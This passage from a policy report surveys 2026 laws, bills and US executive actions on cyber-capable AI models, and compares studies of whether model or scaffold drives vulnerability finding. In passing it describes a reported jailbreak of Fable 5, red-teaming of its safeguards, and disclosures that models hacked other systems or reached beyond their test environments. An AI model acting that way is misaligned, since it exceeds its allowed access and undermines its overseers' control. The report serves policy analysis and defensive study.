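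The World Internet Conference proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. In the hospital case, the developer would be responsible for publishing the weights, the firm for the tools it gave the agent, and the customer for attacking without permission. The division is less clear if the firm set a safe limit that the customer could easily switch off. Only about a quarter of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for the boundaries of responsibility, and about a third had them for agents' permissions and for tracing who was responsible.

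Critics may also say that so many layers would stretch regulators' resources and produce a patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues reply that governments should prepare the alternatives before rules on models have clearly failed. They call for research into which layers are feasible and do not claim that every layer is ready for use.

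## How statutes and bills choose their target

Most rules that legislatures have passed or are considering would not apply to the firm with ten engineers. The laws in the European Union, California and New York, and the main bill before the US Congress, all start with the computing power used to train a model. They differ more in their other conditions, such as a developer's revenue, and in what they count as harm. California's law on catastrophic AI risk, for example, covers a cyberattack that an AI agent carries out alone, but probably not one that a person directs with AI's help.

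### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU AI Act regulates uses and models separately. Its rules on uses apply to high-risk systems, which include both safety components in the supply of water or electricity and software that ranks job applicants. A tool that searches code for vulnerabilities is not listed as high-risk, and the Act's recitals exclude components meant only for cybersecurity from the category of safety components. The rules require high-risk systems to be able to resist attacks, which gives some protection to targets, but they do not restrict hacking tools. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

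The other set of rules applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act sets an initial threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a tenth of the figure in the American texts. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, though its developer can present evidence that it does not.

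Under *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include the tools the model can use. In 2024 the Commission gave scaffolding as one reason a model short of the state of the art might pose systemic risk. Under Recital 111, the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and capability benchmarks should supplement it.

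The Commission could therefore designate an open-weight model because new scaffolds had made it good at hacking, but the duties would fall on the company that released the model. Someone who retrains another company's model can also take on a developer's duties. The Commission suggested in its 2025 guidelines that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. Writing a scaffold involves no training, so the firm with ten engineers would not become a model developer by writing one.

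### Testing with scaffolds under the EU's code

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators assume that a company that follows the Code meets its legal duties. The Code's safety chapter covers four of those duties: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risk, reporting serious incidents, and keeping models secure.

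The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must analyse. It defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The definition covers models that make such attacks possible for less skilled people, and mentions automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and does not require the AI to act on its own.

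The Code also addresses the complaint that developers test only the bare model. Signatories must try as hard to draw out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it would. They must also test it under conditions that match its expected use, with equivalent scaffolding and tools. To determine those conditions, they must consider the products they plan to build and any they know others have built around similar models. Samwald and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model and varying the scaffold, tools, prompts and the computing power available at the time of use.

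If a developer knows that outside groups already run a similar model in a scaffold that makes thousands of attempts to build an exploit, testing its own model with a single prompt would not satisfy the Code. Tests that did satisfy it would still not cover scaffolds built after release.

Once a model is released, the Code relies partly on incident reports. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a developer has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If an intruder runs published weights on private hardware, the developer may not learn that its model was involved.

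### The state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. All of them must publish basic information about a new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

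SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

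This definition leaves out much of what worries people about hacking. If a gang got an exploit from a model, tested it, and used it to shut down a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the part of the definition on cyberattacks because people directed it, even if it caused $2 billion in damage. The same attack by an unsupervised agent would be covered. A thousand separate extortion attacks that cost $2 million each would not count either, since no single incident is large enough.

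New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported in April 2026 that the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. One remaining difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

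Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related laws, and names all three as laws to be replaced by federal rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

That federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its lead sponsors are Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chairs the House Task Force on AI. The bill has one trigger based on the model and others based on the company. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model counts as a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

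More duties apply to a "large" developer, which has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. It must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. The government does not have to approve the model, so the filing is a form of registration rather than licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan also use $1 billion to illustrate entity-based regulation, but they count a single year's spending.

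"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must hire an independent verification organisation in addition to the annual auditor. The auditor checks only whether the company follows its own plan, while the verification organisation judges whether the plan is good enough. The verification organisation reports at least every six months and also covers models the company uses only internally.

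Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh that risk. A model like Mythos Preview could therefore pass because it helps software makers find flaws, even if it could also help intruders. This test avoids treating capability as harm, but the verification organisation must compare benefits and risks that nobody can measure well. The developer also pays the organisation, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this conflict, the bill requires the organisation to hold a government licence, which the government must revoke if the organisation seriously breaches its own assessment plan.

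The bill uses training compute to decide which models it covers, so the developer of a small model that was excellent at hacking would have no duties if training used too little compute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a news report, describes the bill's obligations as depending on what a system can do, which fits the required assessments better than the trigger. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, whereas the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold. Executive Order 14409 avoids relying on compute by using tests of cyber capability to decide which models it covers.

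The FRONTIER Act covers more kinds of harm than SB 53. It keeps SB 53's numerical thresholds and its provision on unsupervised cyberattacks, but adds assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a cyber weapon. It would therefore cover the case of the gang that used a model's exploit against a power grid, provided the gang could not have found similar help elsewhere. It is unclear whether help counts as publicly available if a free open-weight model could have given it. The bill also leaves "cyber weapon" and "cyberattack" undefined, so a court would have to decide, for instance, whether an exploit becomes a weapon when someone writes it or only when someone uses it.

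### Emergency orders and kill switches

Just Security argued in April that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people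 who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts could review a final order, but they could not review a provisional order on its own except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could therefore delay a release for more than six weeks on a preliminary judgement. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought defenders might have needed only a few weeks in the case of Mythos, so the provisional order alone could be useful. It could also be misused, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the bill does not require an attack to be close before the Secretary can act.

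An order could restrict particular people, purposes or channels of access instead of shutting a model down for everyone, or it could apply only until the developer added certain safeguards. For example, the Secretary could stop general release while letting vetted defenders continue their work. The June directive against Fable 5 had no such exception. A property of the model would trigger the order, but the order's terms could depend on who was using the model and how.

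Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that new rules would not matter if the administration kept the unrestricted export-control power it used on that occasion. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration might give another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals, and argue that the limit did not apply. Brookings also wants Congress to change how export controls work.

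Two other proposals would change who can stop a model. According to Fidler and Kristoffersen's *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models. A bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave that decision to private actors.

The kill switch proposals respond mainly to the fear that people will lose control of AI. Lieu's office promoted the House bill under the title *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*. An opinion article against the bill, the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, quotes the bill's stated reason, that AI systems can "go rogue". A switch would be less useful against a human intruder, because the developer of a hosted model can already close the intruder's account. It also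 could not stop copies of a model whose weights have been published.

If Congress passed both House bills as proposed, two departments might claim authority over the same emergency. The FRONTIER Act would override any other law that appeared to authorise an emergency order, unless that law expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. Unless Congress decided beforehand which department was in charge, the courts would have to settle the question during the emergency.

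### Federal rules for models, state rules for use

The FRONTIER Act would also leave the regulation of models mostly to the federal government and the regulation of their use mostly to the states. States could no longer impose new obligations on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. They could still regulate the people and businesses that deploy or use AI through criminal, privacy, consumer protection and other laws.

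The bill's division has a gap because it counts almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model as a developer, whatever the model's size. If a small company fine-tuned an open-weight model for hacking, a state apparently could not make it file AI incident reports, and most of the federal duties would not apply to it either. A company that only wrote a scaffold might count solely as a deployer, and a state could then regulate it. The ten engineers could therefore change which rules applied to them by fine-tuning a model.

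Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the most contested part of the wider package that includes the bill. Saxena describes a separate provision in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. That provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act's own limit on state law has no expiry date.

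LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that six representatives, three from each party, introduced the bill on 23 July and that the House sent it to two committees. On 17 September, according to Saxena, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the parts of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December. The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill in mid-September. In early October, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were still proposals.

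### How far the texts reach scaffolds

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This protects a developer whose model played a trivial part in an attack, but not one whose model wrote the exploit while someone else's scaffold chose the targets, since the model and the scaffold both contributed. Neither text defines how much help counts as material, which would be hard to decide if a weak model succeeded only because a scaffold ran it thousands of times.

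Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that adds a significant new feature to its own model, which could include a scaffold, may have to publish a new report. The Commerce Department would write the criteria. An emergency order would also cover fine-tuned versions of a restricted model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer. An independent company that had already downloaded the weights and built its own scaffold could probably continue.

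| Law or bill | Trigger | Who has duties | Cyber harm | Reach over scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission; separate list of high-risk uses | Model developers; makers and deployers of high-risk systems | In the Code, enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, with no minimum damage | Signatories test models with realistic scaffolds; independent makers of hacking tools have no matching duty |
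| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers, with most duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Unsupervised cyberattack with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No duties on independent builders |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Developers, with most duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Close to California's | No duties on independent builders |
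| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations | Developers, in three tiers set by revenue and AI spending | As in California, plus help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available | May cover a developer's own new features; independent builders mostly outside |

A draft Chinese export ban from October 2026 covers both attack tools and "world-leading" models. Products fall into the first category because of their function, so a tool built around a modest model could qualify. The second category depends on how a model compares with others, which can change whenever a competitor releases a better one. The draft is aimed at exports, not at how people inside China use the same technology.

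Fidler and Kristoffersen welcome the interest in Congress but warn that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. The warning is well founded, because SB 53 and the EU's Code apply the word to different problems. SB 53 addresses AI that attacks without supervision, while the EU's Code includes models that make attacks easier for a person. A legislator could vote for either in the name of cybersecurity without deciding whether the law should stop autonomous attacks, deny help to criminals or protect hospitals.

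## How the United States executive has treated cyber-capable models

While those bills waited in Congress, the Trump administration used existing powers to restrict individual models. President Trump had revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. A draft order that leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion", according to *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by Dean Ball, a former White House official who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation. By late June 2026, officials were deciding which organisations could use particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" that the White House made case by case, without clear rules.

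### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. During those weeks, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had called for models to go through an approval process similar to the one for drugs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that figures aligned with Silicon Valley pushed back, and the White House settled on a voluntary process.

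*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) combines model-level and context-based tools. Section 3, which contains the model-level tool, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

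The trigger is therefore a test result, much as Gupta and Reddie recommended, rather than training compute. Only cyber capability counts, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order leaves open whether testers should give a model an elaborate scaffold, and outsiders cannot check whether they do because the benchmark is secret.

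The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development met the threshold. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would select together. The order does not limit how long the public might have to wait after that release.

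Clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Section 3 therefore creates no such power, but agencies can still use powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the benchmark would give a future mandatory regime what it most needs, a way for the government to measure when a model has become dangerous.

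A voluntary process can also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to identify the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers.

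The order's context-based tools are in sections 2 and 4. Section 2, on defence, told agencies to strengthen federal systems and to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Designating a model as covered can therefore lead the government to give more defenders access to it. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm which are real, and set priorities for patching. This could reduce backlogs like the one that followed the Mythos findings, but the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in 2027.

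Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It lists existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The Justice Department later set up a task force to coordinate such cases, which it announced on 5 November, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force's targets include foreign states, international criminal organisations, and companies or individuals engaged in fraud. It will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures, which could matter to a business whose AI agent breaks into someone else's network. Bracewell thinks it is too early to tell what effect the task force will have.

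### The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power. It issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government did not publish the directive, so the main first-hand account is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's other models remained available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

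The legal basis has to be inferred, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and the two models had not previously been subject to export controls. It is unclear how the department would have connected them to weapons of mass destruction, because the only reason Anthropic heard was about software flaws.

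The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company described the method as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. If this description is complete, the directive was a response to a kind of request that software maintainers make routinely. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

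Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but its account has some independent support. CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* reports that the administration relied on private companies' threat reports, and that these described capabilities already available in older commercial, open-source and Chinese models. Officials may also have had classified evidence that neither Anthropic nor the reporters saw.

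Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It designed its own safeguards to make each jailbreak either narrow in effect or very hard to find, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A workable rule would therefore need to specify how much a jailbreak must unlock before the government can withdraw a model. Anthropic's statement supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

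The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. According to Stratfor, Anthropic said on 26 June that the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. The practical effects may last longer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

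### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI also delayed its next release, this time without a directive. On 26 June the company introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Stratfor reports that the company also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

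Sources differ on when the restriction ended. Leicht and Phillips-Robins date it to the end of June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The later date fits De Mooy's description of a two-week limited release.

At that point the agencies had not finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. They reportedly completed it in early August, and the White House kept it secret. On 13 October, Adam Conner wrote in Lawfare that it was still unpublished (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, is the think tank's vice president for technology policy. He asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents developers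 from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues that officials could publish the cyber capabilities that trigger a review while keeping the test questions secret. American export rules on encryption have long worked this way. The government published the key length, in bits, above which controls applied, so companies could determine their own obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. A threshold for hacking would be much harder to define than a key length, as the vague wording of developers' own policies suggests, but even a rough one would help a company plan a release.

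### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord whose full title, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both halves of the title refer to the same document. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to adopt the term "super intelligence", which he prefers to "artificial intelligence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

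The companies committed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, and ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. (Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done so, or had reached beyond their test environments.) An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor will assess them independently, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

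These promises are a form of entity-based regulation, if voluntary promises count as regulation. They cover models still in training, but they do not require a company to show a model to the government or delay a release. A company could keep every promise and still sell a model that writes exploits for its customers, provided its controls worked as the company intended.

The accord is also hard to enforce. The National Law Review notes that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

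Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to implement the accord. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). When it started work in mid-October, it nevertheless told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

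CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a meeting on 3 December at which officials and the companies agreed on dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a first board committee meeting to review compliance.

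The accord added a third kind of rule to the administration's policy, but little of that policy can legally compel a private company to do anything:

| Measure | What triggers it | Whom it can compel | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, section 2 | Nothing; agencies had deadlines | Federal agencies | Ordinary security policy |
| Order, section 3, and the framework | Result on a classified cyber test | Nobody | Model-level |
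| Order, section 4 | Use of AI in a computer crime | Anyone American prosecutors can reach | Use-based |
| June directive | A government decision about two named models | Anthropic | Model-level, with terms based on users' nationality |
| Accord | A company's signature | Nobody directly | Entity-based |

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the administration now runs a licensing system in all but name. He accepts that no single step created one, but says the steps together let the president determine what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access, and when the public can use it. The order uses the word "voluntary", but developers also know what happened to Anthropic ten days later. Conner thinks the export controls work as an implicit threat against every later model. His main evidence is that, two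 weeks after the directive, OpenAI accepted a limited launch it did not want.

The timing supports Conner's account but doesn't prove it. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, either to protect its relationship with an important customer or because it shared some of the government's concern. Still, a request works like an order if the company believes that refusing would bring a directive.

Ball, who is much friendlier to the administration, reached a similar conclusion. In a Hyperdimensional essay, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, he called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that not even the government knew what a company had to do to pass. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since the government allowed both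 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 to go on general release within about two weeks of his essay. But it did so before the framework was complete, which supports his complaint that companies could not know in advance what would satisfy the government.

A Just Security essay on the order says companies might join a voluntary scheme even without a threat, because industries often accept such rules out of self-interest. It suggests looking at how the order empowers both the White House and the companies. Under section 3, for example, a participating developer helps choose which organisations get its model early. It could lose that influence over access under a statute with fixed criteria.

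Conner would keep the government's power to restrict models. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that the president exercises the power alone and in secret. In hypothetical cases, an administration could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election. Conner considers these cases plausible because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply chain risk. He wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, require disclosure and judicial review, and perhaps have the power to overturn the restrictions.

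### Discretion without standards

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the accord to the government's other actions. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord for letting companies choose auditors who need no government licence. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that broke its promises, because the companies made them in public.

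The Cato Institute objects that the accord defines what companies must do but not what the government may do. In a separate commentary, Cato reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The government has published no threshold for cooperation and does not have to give reasons, and Cato sees no way for a company to appeal. A president could therefore punish a developer for answers he considered "too woke" by calling its model dangerous, which Cato regards as a threat to free speech.

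Companies may have some recourse, since the administration has had to defend its separate supply chain designation of Anthropic in federal court. But a company challenging an unexplained order has little to argue against.

One reply to Cato is that fixed procedures may be too slow. Jordan Rae Kelly, a cyber official in Trump's first White House, told CyberScoop that the government once took days or weeks to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability it had found. She thinks that pace is no longer practical when AI finds flaws in seconds and attackers exploit them in minutes. She sees merit in the administration's position, though she does not think it has been clear. The need for speed may justify acting before a full hearing, but it does not explain why the government would need to withhold its reasons months later.

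Another reply is that the executive has few better tools. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private directives to individual companies unless the government considers broader safety rules. Critics who want to limit the executive's discretion must therefore either seek a statute that sets those limits or accept that the executive will have no power to stop a release.

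### The case for government review

Many critics of the process support some review of cyber-capable models. De Mooy calls such a review reasonable in principle, because governments have for decades reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Ball considers the administration's security concerns legitimate. A review can also give defenders early warning, and intelligence agencies may know about threats the developer does not.

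These benefits depend on the reviewers' competence. In late June, Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI. Senior officials had recently hired a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body that tests models, and fired him within days. CAISI's other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. The June order gave the central role to the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that security agencies tend towards secrecy and struggle to adapt to commercial technology. They propose starting with voluntary reviews at CAISI.

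Leicht and Phillips-Robins also doubt that an arbitrary process would make anyone reliably safer, because passing it might depend as much on good relations with the government as on a model's safety. They particularly worry that a developer's executives might hesitate to tell the government about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model if doing so could lead to an unexplained shutdown. Officials would then lose time they could have used to prepare defences. Section 3 of the order is especially vulnerable to this problem because it relies on developers to bring their models forward.

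## How much of the capability lies in the model and how much in the scaffold

Opponents of regulating models often claim that a good scaffold lets an ordinary model do what Mythos Preview did. If they are right, restricting the best model withholds very little capability. Researchers can test the claim by changing either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed. Several of the results people cite come from tests that changed both at once, and many come from companies that sell scaffolds.

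The answer also depends on the task. Finding a possible flaw, verifying that it is real and building a working exploit require different skills, and a scaffold helps more with some than with others.

### Finding a flaw in isolated code

Sceptics of Anthropic's claims often cite an April 2026 study by AISLE, Fort's company, which sells a system for finding and repairing flaws. Fort tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort gave eight models only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw and told them that some of its input came from the network. Each model got a single request and had no tools. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected the flaw.

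The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, even though Fort again gave the models only the relevant function and added a hint about the kind of arithmetic to consider. One of the eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's maintainers. Another model explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

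Fort calls this pattern a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model's skill at one security task does not reliably predict its skill at another. In another test, Fort showed over 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but is not. A very small model answered correctly where several expensive ones failed. Fort first ran that test in May 2025, and some newer models now pass it.

Detecting the FreeBSD flaw eight times out of eight is limited evidence of skill, because a model that called every function faulty would get the same score. After Fort published the study, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the patched version of the function. Fort then gave the patched function to seven models, most of them three times, and published the results on 9 April. The models correctly called the code safe in only 6 of 19 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.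 The others had worked out how much room was left in the memory buffer in the original code, so they hadn't simply been guessing, but they couldn't reliably recognise that the patch had solved the problem.

Fort acknowledges that isolating the function made the task easier and that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in an unaided search. However, Fort argues that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search in the same way before the model assesses the code. That is reasonable, but the scaffold has to find the right function without knowing where the flaw is, and the April study did not test whether it could.

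### Finding a flaw in a whole program

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the same two flaws but gave them less help. The researchers gave each model the entire file that contained a flaw and a general instruction to find the vulnerability, and ran each test eight times. No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw. Opus 4.6 identified the wrong function as the source of the flaw in all eight attempts on the OpenBSD file.

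The researchers then gave the models only the faulty OpenBSD function, without Fort's hint. Opus 4.6 now identified at least two of the flaw's three components in every attempt, but all three only once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the flaw in all eight attempts. Semgrep presents the test as rebutting claims that ordinary models can match Mythos, but the result also supports part of Fort's argument, because narrowing the search made Opus 4.6 much more accurate.

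Eight attempts are also far fewer than the thousand runs that Anthropic's researchers made on OpenBSD. A model that found a flaw in one attempt out of 200, on average, would have a 4% chance of finding it in eight attempts and a 99% chance in a thousand. Semgrep's test therefore shows that these models were unreliable, but not that they would have failed with a thousand attempts.

Fort's next project was a scanner that looked for flaws without being told where they were. Fort, in *System Over Model*, explains that the scanner, nano-analyzer, uses a cheap model in three stages. The model writes a short briefing on each file, searches the file for flaws with the help of that briefing, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. Fort tried it on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the patch. Three of the models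 had also taken part in the April study:

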